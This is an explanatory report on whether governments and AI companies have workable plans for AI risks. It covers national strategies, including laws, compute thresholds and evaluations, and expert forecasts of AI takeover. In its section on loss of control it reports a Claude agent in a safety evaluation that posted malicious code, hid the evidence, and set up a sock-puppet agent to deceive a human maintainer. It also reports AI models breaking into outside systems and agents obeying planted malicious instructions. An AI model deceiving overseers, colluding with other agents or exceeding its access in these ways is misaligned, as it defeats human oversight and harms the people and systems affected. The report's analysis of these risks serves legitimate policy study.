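# Is there a plan for managing AI's risks? National strategies, an IAEA for AI and the obstacles to both

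## What would count as a plan for AI's risks?

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance is the body of laws, institutions and agreements through which governments, companies and international organisations try to steer AI and limit the harm it does. Most of the debate is about frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the systems built on them. A few companies, nearly all American or Chinese, make these models, and some say they are working towards superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks.

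States have licences, inspectors and emergency plans for nuclear power. People disagree about whether anyone has the equivalent for AI, and many researchers, officials and company executives say that nobody does. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London foreign-policy institute Chatham House, describes international AI governance as "at risk of failure" and suggests that states may start to coordinate only after a crisis.

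### The main risks

The first danger is misuse. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in 2026 that AI could breach the defences of governments and businesses within months, according to Scripps News' *AI could breach government and business defenses in months not years*. Outside researchers have already used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to reach the internal code of a rival company, OpenAI, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). *Is Anyone in Control of AI?* (Rhodes, 2026) cites Anthropic's announcement that it had blocked scientists from using Claude for work that could have led to biological weapons.

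Loss of control means that an AI system pursues something its makers did not intend and resists correction. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) recounts a case from a lecture by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. During a 2026 safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, a Claude agent (a system that carries out long tasks by itself) posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. To get past a human maintainer, the agent hid the evidence and set up a second agent, which posed as an ordinary user and vouched for the request.

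AI can also make war more likely or harder to stop. According to Rhodes, Houthi forces in Yemen used it to imitate an enemy commander's voice and order a retreat. The larger worry is the race to build AI into military command systems while international rules lag behind, which the Global Challenges Foundation's *AI in military decision-making* (2025) describes.

Concentration of power has no comparable incident yet, so the example has to come from a scenario. In March 2025, about 30 Canadian officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa to work through possible futures. In one of them, a single actor that no other state can restrain holds the world's only controllable superintelligence. *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's summary of the workshop, adds that the actor need not be a state and might be a chief executive with a few allies.

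Economic disruption is the most familiar danger. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to affect almost 40 per cent of jobs worldwide, making some more productive and eliminating others. Programming shows how quickly work can change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

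A measure that reduces one of these dangers can worsen another. Restricting control of the strongest models to very few people makes it easier to stop terrorists from using them, but it also concentrates power. Cass-Beggs and da Mota count slow adoption as a security risk too, because a country that falls behind may decline economically and militarily. A government therefore has to decide which risks to prioritize.

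### From chips to release

Building a frontier model requires specialised chips, whose processing power is known as compute. Nvidia designs most of these chips and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes them. Amazon, Google and Microsoft install them in data centres, and developers such as Google and OpenAI build the models. Chatham House lists these firms to show how few companies control each stage of the supply chain.

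A model is a huge set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that start out random. During training, computers run text through the model, compare its prediction of each next word fragment, or token, with the real one, and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of tokens, the model can write, translate and program. Developers then train it further on people's ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check. This later training favours whatever scores well. For that reason, Christiano, who helped invent the version that uses human ratings, thinks it cannot guarantee that a model shares its makers' aims.

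Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOP per parameter per token. A model with 500 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens needs about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Legislators like the measure because a developer can calculate it before training begins. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk".

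Governments can intervene at each stage:

| Stage | What a government could do |
|---|---|
| Chips | Restrict exports, or keep a register of who owns them |
| Data centres | Make owners report customers who rent very large amounts of compute |
| Training | Require notice or a licence (official permission) above a set size |
| Before release | Test the model for dangerous abilities, and delay or forbid its release |
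| After release | Require monitoring and incident reports, and order a company to withdraw the model |

The early stages are easier to watch. Chips come out of a few factories and a large data centre is hard to hide, whereas a finished model is a file that a thief can copy. Constantin reports Christiano as saying that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got enough access to both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. A company can withdraw a model only while it runs the model on its own servers. It cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A rule that applies only at release does not cover a company's internal use of a model, which now includes much of its programming.

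### How far informed people disagree

Christiano told the audience at the Hinton Lectures that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. The AI Safety Foundation's *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026* lists the event for 9–11 November in Toronto. The host was Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks. Christiano once led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He later headed safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute, and he had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. By his definition, recorded in *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), a takeover means that AI systems with their own goals "call the shots" and a person who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as one individual against the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible, but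 he hopes it is lower because he hopes governments will slow development down.

A week later Christiano gave one-year figures in an interview for Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*. He said the risk of a takeover looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", a statement about orders of magnitude that headlines reported as 10 per cent. He also saw perhaps a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year at the current pace. He spoke as a private citizen, and these are personal judgements without a formal model that others could check. They do carry some weight because they reflect a change of mind. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) says he had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe. He changed his mind partly because AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

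The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers a different question, so its results contradict this less than they seem to. Between 20 April and 11 May, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in prediction) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that beats professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a one-in-four chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' median was 2047.

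Multiplying the experts' two figures gives a chance of roughly 20 per cent by 2039. Christiano gives a higher chance to a harder milestone within one year. Part of this large gap may be due to timing, because the panel finished months before the results that alarmed Christiano. The median expert also predicted that, by the end of 2026, the longest software task any model would complete with 80 per cent reliability would be one that takes a human 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, had already credited a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with 3.1 hours.

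The institute did not ask the experts how likely a takeover was, so its dates cannot be used to refute his. It found that 57.5 per cent of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years. On average, the experts gave an 11 per cent chance that AI's effects by 2040 would rival those of the rise of humans.

Others reject the premise. The AI ethicist Joanna Bryson wrote in September that "AI will not 'launch' in the next six months". Her *AI will not "launch" again* (2026) identifies the urgent dangers as a contested American election, war and inequality. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport dismisses the extinction scenarios but finds the nearer harms worrying and "entirely avoidable". According to Constantin's *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (2026), the Pentagon rejected an extinction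 warning that several AI scientists had endorsed. Yet most of the national security professionals surveyed for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), some of them former senior US officials, put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for the sake of American leadership in AI.

Individual forecasters also change their estimates. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks researchers at the AI Futures Project who pushed their AGI dates back during 2025, two of whom then brought them forward in 2026. A plan that depends on one date is therefore a poor one. Participants in the Ottawa workshop considered scenarios ranging from a stall in AI progress to superintelligence by 2030, and concluded that governments should prepare for the whole range.

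### The claim that nobody has a plan

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. In *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe politicians who expect engineers to solve the problem and engineers who expect regulation to solve it. They write that nearly everyone in power imagines that "somebody else is going to solve the issue". Rhodes, a former adviser to President Obama, heard much the same a year later: the companies say that only government can slow them down, the government leaves the pace to the market, and both point to China. Rhodes calls it a myth that nothing can be done.

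*Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, which Bilge (2026) wrote with Andrea Miotti for the campaign group ControlAI, states its verdict in its title. Christiano made a narrower complaint, telling Patel that current ways of assessing and governing AI's risks are probably too undeveloped to catch the first signs of trouble or produce a suitable response.

A plan for AI's risks could be a technical plan for keeping a superintelligence under control, or a plan for society that sets out who decides, with what authority, and what happens if the engineers fail. On the technical side, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of working, and Patel's heading for the end of the interview describes the best available plan as "build the plane as we fly it". A government without a technical plan could still have a plan for society, and would need it more.

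Plenty of plans exist on paper. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* sets out in detail how the United States, China and other countries could delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, but its authors hold no public office. The critics see no plan that somebody with authority has adopted and can carry out.

The opposing view is that society does not need a master plan. It copes with crime, fire and computer viruses through many separate measures, which can improve as people learn. A master plan written today would rest on forecasts that nobody can trust. Some researchers go further and would prioritize resilience, the ability to absorb shocks, over any attempt to control AI's development. The Five Eyes' advice on cyberattacks would build this kind of resilience. It is to patch faulty software, replace old systems and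 limit access to critical ones, all of which helps whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or never.

CNAS (2025), from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, proposes steps of this kind for the US government, including protection for whistleblowers and better information from developers. But it also proposes a lead agency for AI risks and contingency plans for emergencies, which are parts of a plan by any ordinary definition. The piecemeal approach is most persuasive for harms that are individually small and leave time to learn. It is less useful against a takeover of the kind Christiano describes, because nobody could correct the mistake afterward.

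### A seven-part test

The following test is this report's own, and no government or international body has endorsed it. Several laws and documents can pass the test together, so it does not favour a single master plan.

1. A stated goal, clear enough to settle which risk comes first when two conflict.
2. An assessment of the threats, up to date, that covers unlikely disasters as well as likely nuisances.
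3. A responsible body: one office that answers for the result.
4. Legal powers to demand information, inspect, and stop a training run or a release. Access that a company grants voluntarily does not count, because the company can withdraw it.
5. Thresholds that trigger action, such as a quantity of compute or a result on a test of dangerous abilities, together with the action that follows.
6. Money and staff in proportion to the task.
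7. A fallback if prevention fails, for example after the theft of a model or a successful attack on a power grid.

The sixth part is easy to underrate. According to Chatham House, the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act, while industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending for 2026 alone at $527 billion. Most regulators cannot test a frontier model themselves and rely on what developers choose to show them. O'Brien, Williams and colleagues point out in *Building AI Surge Capacity* that the US government lacks the specialists to handle an AI security crisis and has no quick way to bring in outsiders.

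Britain's pandemic planning shows that an official strategy can exist for years and still fail. The United Kingdom published one in 2011, with a goal and a lead department, and in 2019 an international index ranked the country second in the world for readiness. The strategy dealt with influenza and assumed that nobody could stop a new virus from spreading, so it made no provision for large-scale testing, tracing and isolation. A national exercise in 2016 found that existing plans could not cope with a severe pandemic, and much of the work it called for was still undone when Covid-19 arrived. Britain's public inquiry into Covid-19 concluded in 2024 that the government had almost entirely abandoned its strategy as soon as it faced the disease. Ministers then imposed a national lockdown that nobody had planned for. The strategy thus passed on the first and third parts and failed on the second,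 sixth and seventh. An AI strategy that covered criminal hackers in detail but ignored systems that their own makers cannot control would have the same defect.

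## Do the leading governments have a coherent strategy?

American federal policy nearly has that defect. As of December 2026, it covers AI that helps people break into computers in some detail, but barely addresses AI that its developers cannot control. The gap matters abroad too, because American companies build most of the leading models. China and the European Union (EU) have stronger legal powers over AI companies, and Britain has some of the best-informed testers in any government. But none of the four has all seven parts of a plan.

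### The American goal is to win

President Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order, reproduced by CounselStack, which told officials to write an action plan and review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. The revocation ended a reporting rule that no federal rule has replaced. It had required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to tell the Commerce Department about the training run, how it protected the model's weights and the results of its safety tests.

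The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. Its stated goal is "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and most of its roughly 90 recommendations concern faster permits for data centres, exports of American AI and lighter regulation. To limit misuse, the plan also assigns a federal testing centre to check whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and it would require federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their customers.

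The plan comes closest to addressing loss of control in a short passage on research. It acknowledges that the inner workings of frontier models are "poorly understood", which makes them hard to trust in defence work, and recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, fund studies of how models work and how to control them. The recommendation is sensible, but the passage treats unpredictability as an obstacle to using AI. The plan doesn't consider a scenario in which a system resists correction, or make any official responsible for responding to one.

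All this is fairly coherent as a strategy for competition. Its supporters argue that a country that slows down gives China the lead, and with it the power to set the rules. But the administration has been inconsistent in pursuing that strategy. The plan calls for stricter enforcement of export controls on advanced chips, yet in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chip to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Staying ahead of China also doesn't, by itself, address the risk that American developers will build a model they cannot control.

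### A voluntary preview of dangerous models

Fear of hacking changed US policy in 2026. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos were exposing alarming weaknesses in software, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that Trump planned to sign an order in May but backed out because he worried that American companies would lose their lead. Under an earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days of access to new models before release. The version he signed on 2 June reduced that to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

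The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how order 14409 works. A small group of national security officials builds a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, sets the threshold and decides which models exceed it. The government then asks the developer of such a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days' access before the model is first released to "trusted partners". These partners are companies that run critical infrastructure, and they get the model early so that they can repair their defences before everybody else has it. By August the administration had finalised the arrangements, an official said in CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

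The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA director both writes the standard and applies it, so nobody outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE's, as independent assessors and publishing the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. There is a decent case for keeping the tests themselves secret, since a developer could train a model to do well on a published test, but that doesn't justify letting one official review the agency's own work.

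The order has weaknesses that an independent assessor would not fix. Developers may decline to take part, and the government gains no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The threshold is based on hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at deceiving its operators could fall below it. The 30 days are counted back from release, so a company can use a model internally for months, including to build its successor, before the government sees it.

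### The White House accord

By September, OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. On 29 September, Trump gathered industry leaders and published a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The chip designer Nvidia signed it, as did five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, interprets the accord as making self-regulation the official American response to AI's risks.

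The title can mislead, because on the same day Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the words "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The legal definition stayed the same, so American officials may now use "super intelligence" to refer to ordinary AI such as a spam filter. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the president's science adviser got 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress.

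The accord does mention the central problem. Its signatories agree to monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of their models, give their oversight staff enough power to stop the models from hacking, bring in outside evaluators, and have an independent board committee review the results. But Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing any of this. Trump called the deal morally binding and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The text leaves room for future laws, but Trump opposed federal legislation at the time and Congress could not agree on any. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had already made an earlier House report's proposals obsolete.

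### Old agencies, old powers

The federal government tests AI models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It was the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, when the administration renamed it and refocused it on national security and American competitiveness. CAISI has no power to demand a model, so its access to the strongest American models depends on their developers' consent. It tests American companies' unreleased models under agreements that either side can end. It needs no permission to test open-weight models, including Chinese ones. In a September 2025 evaluation of China's DeepSeek, CAISI found that agents built on one DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

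The institute is also short of money. Congress allowed it up to $10 million for the 2024 financial year. Industry estimates put the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 at more than 50,000 times that amount.

The agency with real legal force is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), founded in 1914, which can investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and compel companies to hand over documents. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) that the FTC had demanded records of safety incidents and safeguards from both companies, in a probe that began in the summer. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The probe is something of a reversal, because the Action Plan had recommended reviewing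 the FTC's earlier investigations in case they burdened AI innovation. Duball noticed that Trump left the FTC out when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI.

The FTC gives the voluntary accord a little legal weight, because a company that publicly promises outside audits and then skips them may have deceived its customers. In a 2021 settlement, the agency made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms trained on users' pictures without proper consent. But the FTC generally acts after a business has harmed or misled somebody. It would have little basis for action against a developer that was candid about a dangerous training run and carried on. The investigation may well produce the best record of what went wrong in 2026, but it would not decide which models are too dangerous to build.

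### The states have the binding laws

The legal definition of loss of control in the United States comes from a state law, California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and puts the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model might do this by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

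Large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing such risks. They must report on each new model when they release it. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models that they use only internally, a stage that the federal order does not cover. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

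California's law lets each company choose the level of danger at which it will act, and the state cannot stop a training run or a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. OpenAI was reportedly seeking money in September at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, Basu writes, so a $1 million fine would hardly affect it. The law may matter more in court. According to Duball, a class action over the Hugging Face break-in cites it in arguing that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying its system acted autonomously.

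New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies will then have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and repeat violations can bring penalties of up to $3 million each. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

Washington has repeatedly tried to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. By November, Republicans were looking for another way to pass a ban, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). In December, Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers onerous. But an executive order cannot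 repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center has fought each of these moves, arguing that no president or agency has that power.

The best argument for overriding the states is that AI is a national matter. Fifty sets of rules are expensive to follow, and a state emergency office has no intelligence service or foreign policy. Opponents reply that Congress would be removing the only binding rules before writing any others. The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan tried to meet that objection in June 2026 with a 269-page draft, the Great American AI Act. It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and in exchange require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes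 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

The state laws therefore stand, and the dispute will continue in Congress, which the Democrats won in November. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks the Democrats' victory could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers.

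### China licenses public services

Unlike the other three governments, China requires companies to get official clearance before they offer a chatbot to the public. It regulates AI through narrower rules rather than a single law like the EU's, and most of these rules come from its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China.

China's most important AI rules are the Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023. A provider whose service could influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register with the regulator. Under a technical standard from February 2024, the provider compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. It also compiles at least 500 questions the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least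 95 per cent of those it is asked. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. Since September 2025 providers have also had to label AI-made text, pictures, sound and video, both visibly and in the file's metadata.

Registration is close to a licence, and the regulator can suspend a service that breaks the rules. But the risks at the top of the standard's list are political, such as content that undermines state power or "socialist values". A model could easily meet the standard and still be good at hacking. The Interim Measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory's internal use of a new model, much as the American order doesn't.

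Chinese officials write about loss of control more plainly than their American counterparts. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles and discusses the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The framework is guidance and carries no penalties. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds a general commitment to monitor and assess AI risks but gives little detail on how.

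China's revised national emergency plan, published in February 2025, includes AI among the hazards that officials should prepare for. At a Politburo study session that April, Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. Few governments have put the subject so high on the agenda. But China has not published a detailed plan that would tell a data centre, a ministry or an AI company what to do if a model escaped its operators' control. The government also wants China to lead the world in AI by 2030. Its usual position is that development and security must advance together, but this doesn't establish which takes priority when they conflict.

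### The European Union has the strongest law

The EU's AI Act comes closest to a full legal regime for frontier models. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the European Commission gained the power to enforce them only on 2 August 2026. Companies that released a model before August 2025 have until August 2027 to make it comply.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model passes, or is certain to pass, the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the Act presumes "systemic risk", meaning the potential for harm on a large scale across the EU. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a smaller model if its abilities warrant it. A provider of a model with systemic risk has four further duties:

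- to test the model, including by deliberately attacking it
- to assess and reduce the systemic risks
- to record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
- to protect the model and its hardware against theft and attack

The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so a training run of 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP falls under the European rules but not the Californian ones. Both thresholds become less meaningful as training methods improve. *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold per year. At that rate, abilities that take 10²⁶ FLOP to train in one year would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ the next and 1.1 × 10²⁵ the year after. A model as capable as those California's rules were meant to cover could then fall far below the state's threshold and barely above the EU's. The European Commission can change its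 threshold without a new law. In California, an agency must review the definitions every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

The Act's duties are broad, so the Commission had independent experts write a Code of Practice, which appeared in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and companies that follow the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter names four risks that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Signatories set levels of risk in advance, say which they consider acceptable, and explain what they will do when a model reaches each level. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

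If the Commission suspects a serious risk, it can demand documents, evaluate the model directly or through outside experts, and require the company to reduce the danger. As a last resort, it can restrict the model or order its withdrawal from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €30 billion, the maximum would be €900 million.

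Four months is too short to know how firmly the Commission will use these powers. The Act governs only models on the European market, and nearly all the leading frontier models come from companies elsewhere. The Commission could keep an American model out of Europe, but it could not stop a training run in Texas, and a company that never sold its strongest model in Europe would have to tell the Commission little about it. The Act also does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

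Other parts of the Act have been delayed. Its rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, were due to apply from August 2026. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, after companies complained that the technical standards were not ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on December 2027 for most of these uses and August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The delay does not affect the duties for frontier models, but it suggests that European regulators are under a lot of pressure to be lenient.

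### Europe's missing strategy

A law is only part of a strategy, and Negele and colleagues conclude that existing European strategies "do not yet match the potential stakes" of AGI. Their report, from RAND Europe and the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans at most economically useful cognitive work. They think it could plausibly arrive between 2030 and 2040, or sooner. They also quote a 2025 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026.

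Much of their evidence is about competitiveness. Europe has about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, against roughly 75 per cent for the United States. Its start-ups attract 6 per cent of global venture funding for AI, and its best models trail American and Chinese ones by six to twelve months. These figures show that Europe is dependent, which weakens its position in any negotiation, but not that it is unprepared for an accident, and more data centres would not automatically make it safer.

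Negele and colleagues' points about institutions bear more directly on risk. Several departments of the Commission and 27 national governments share responsibility for AI, with limited coordination. National governments control defence, intelligence and critical infrastructure, and there is no clear mechanism for acting jointly. Decisions by consensus are slow in a crisis. The AI Office, which supervises frontier models for the Commission, is comparatively well staffed but has a narrow mandate and a relatively limited budget. Because Europe has no leading frontier developers, its policy makers often rely on outside sources, which makes technical claims harder to judge. This assessment is an informed judgement based on a review of about 300 publications up to November 2025, and it predates the Commission's new enforcement powers.

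They propose that von der Leyen commission an AGI Preparedness Report, modeled on Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. That report drew its influence from the standing of its author, a former prime minister of Italy and head of the European Central Bank. A similarly prominent person would lead a strong technical team, finish within months, and present the result to the heads of government at a special meeting. The report would cover how Europe can gain from AGI without losing its independence, how its societies can prepare for lost jobs and new security threats, and what Europe wants from global governance. It would also divide tasks between the EU and its member states.

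Negele and colleagues want another report because, they argue, Europe could waste a fortune on the wrong investments or fail to secure access to technology it cannot do without. An agreed account of the problem would help governments that now start from different assumptions. The Draghi report is not a wholly encouraging precedent, because a year after its publication the European Policy Innovation Council, a think tank that tracks its recommendations, found that the EU had fully carried out only about 11 per cent of them. An AGI report would supply an assessment and perhaps a goal, but the powers, money and emergency arrangements would still depend on 27 governments.

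### Britain tests models but cannot stop them

Britain has the reverse of the EU's problem. Its AI Security Institute probably knows more about frontier models than any regulator in Brussels, but it has no legal power over those models. The institute grew out of a taskforce that received an initial £100 million. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It has a budget of around £66 million a year and has hired researchers from leading AI companies.

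The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on tests of more than 30 models. The best models could complete about half of the institute's apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from roughly a tenth two years earlier. Testers found ways around the safeguards of every system they examined, although this took far longer on some newer models. Britain's pandemic planners lacked this kind of up-to-date evidence about threats. The institute also studies loss of control directly, and the Claude agent that invented an accomplice did so in one of the institute's evaluations.

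However, developers give the institute access voluntarily and decide what to do with its findings. If its staff concluded that a model was too dangerous to release, they could tell the company and ministers, but ministers have no AI law that would let them block the release.

Britain's Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July said the government would seek to establish appropriate legislation. Nearly two and a half years later, Parliament has passed no such law. The government has meanwhile put more emphasis on growth. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 is mostly about data centres, skills and the use of AI in public services.

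Britain does have a general emergency power for a real catastrophe. The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets ministers make temporary regulations, which in principle they could use to order a data centre in Britain, but not one in Virginia, to shut down. They did not use this power even during Covid-19, and they would still need to know beforehand whom to call and what to switch off.

### The four governments compared

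The table gives the position in December 2026. "Partly" covers a wide range, from a law with gaps to a statement of intent.

| Part of a plan | United States | China | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A goal that ranks the risks | Partly: a clear goal, to win, but no ranking of risks | No: development and security together | No: separate aims for safety and competitiveness | No: growth and security side by side |
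| Assessment of the threats | Partly: detailed on hacking, in secret | Partly: guidance covers loss of control | Partly: companies assess their own models | Yes: regular government testing |
| A responsible body | No: NSA, CAISI, FTC and the states share the work | Partly: the internet regulator, for public services | Partly: the AI Office, outside defence | No: the institute only advises |
| Legal powers | Partly: state reporting laws and the FTC | Partly: clearance before public launch | Yes, for models on the European market | No |
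| Thresholds that trigger action | Partly: reports to states, a request for federal access | Partly: public launch triggers tests, mainly of content | Partly: a compute threshold, but companies set the danger levels | No |
| Money and staff in proportion | No | Unclear: no published budget | No | Partly: enough for testing |
| A fallback | Partly, for cyberattacks only | Partly: a general commitment | No joint plan | Partly: general emergency powers |

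Combining the best parts of each government's strategy would produce a respectable plan for dealing with chatbots and hackers, but it would still lack a published fallback for loss of control. A secret one may exist, since governments don't publish all their emergency plans. But the companies, hospitals and power grid operators that would have to act on it would need to know their part, and there is no sign that they do.

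No government has a goal specific enough for officials to use in deciding what to sacrifice when two risks conflict. For example, they may have to decide whether to confine a dangerous model to a few trusted companies and accept the resulting concentration of power. None of the four governments has set a level of danger at which a developer must stop. The thresholds now in law trigger paperwork, tests or a request for access, and laws that require a company to name a stopping point let the company choose it. None of the four has an AI law that allows an official to halt a training run because of what the model might become able to do.

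## Can the AI companies' own safety plans fill the gap?

An AI company can stop its own training run or cancel a release without anyone's permission, and in the autumn of 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic held models back. Each has a safety framework, a document that sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous and what the company will do when a model acquires them. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google followed with similar documents. California's law now requires large developers to have such a framework, but each company still writes its own.

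### How a framework works

A framework begins with capability thresholds, which describe things a model might be able to do that would make a catastrophe much more likely, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. The company tests its major new models with exam questions, attempts by experts to extract dangerous help, and trials that compare people working with and without the model. If a model reaches a threshold, or the testers cannot rule out that it has, the company must put specified safeguards in place. Its executives then decide whether those safeguards are good enough to release the model.

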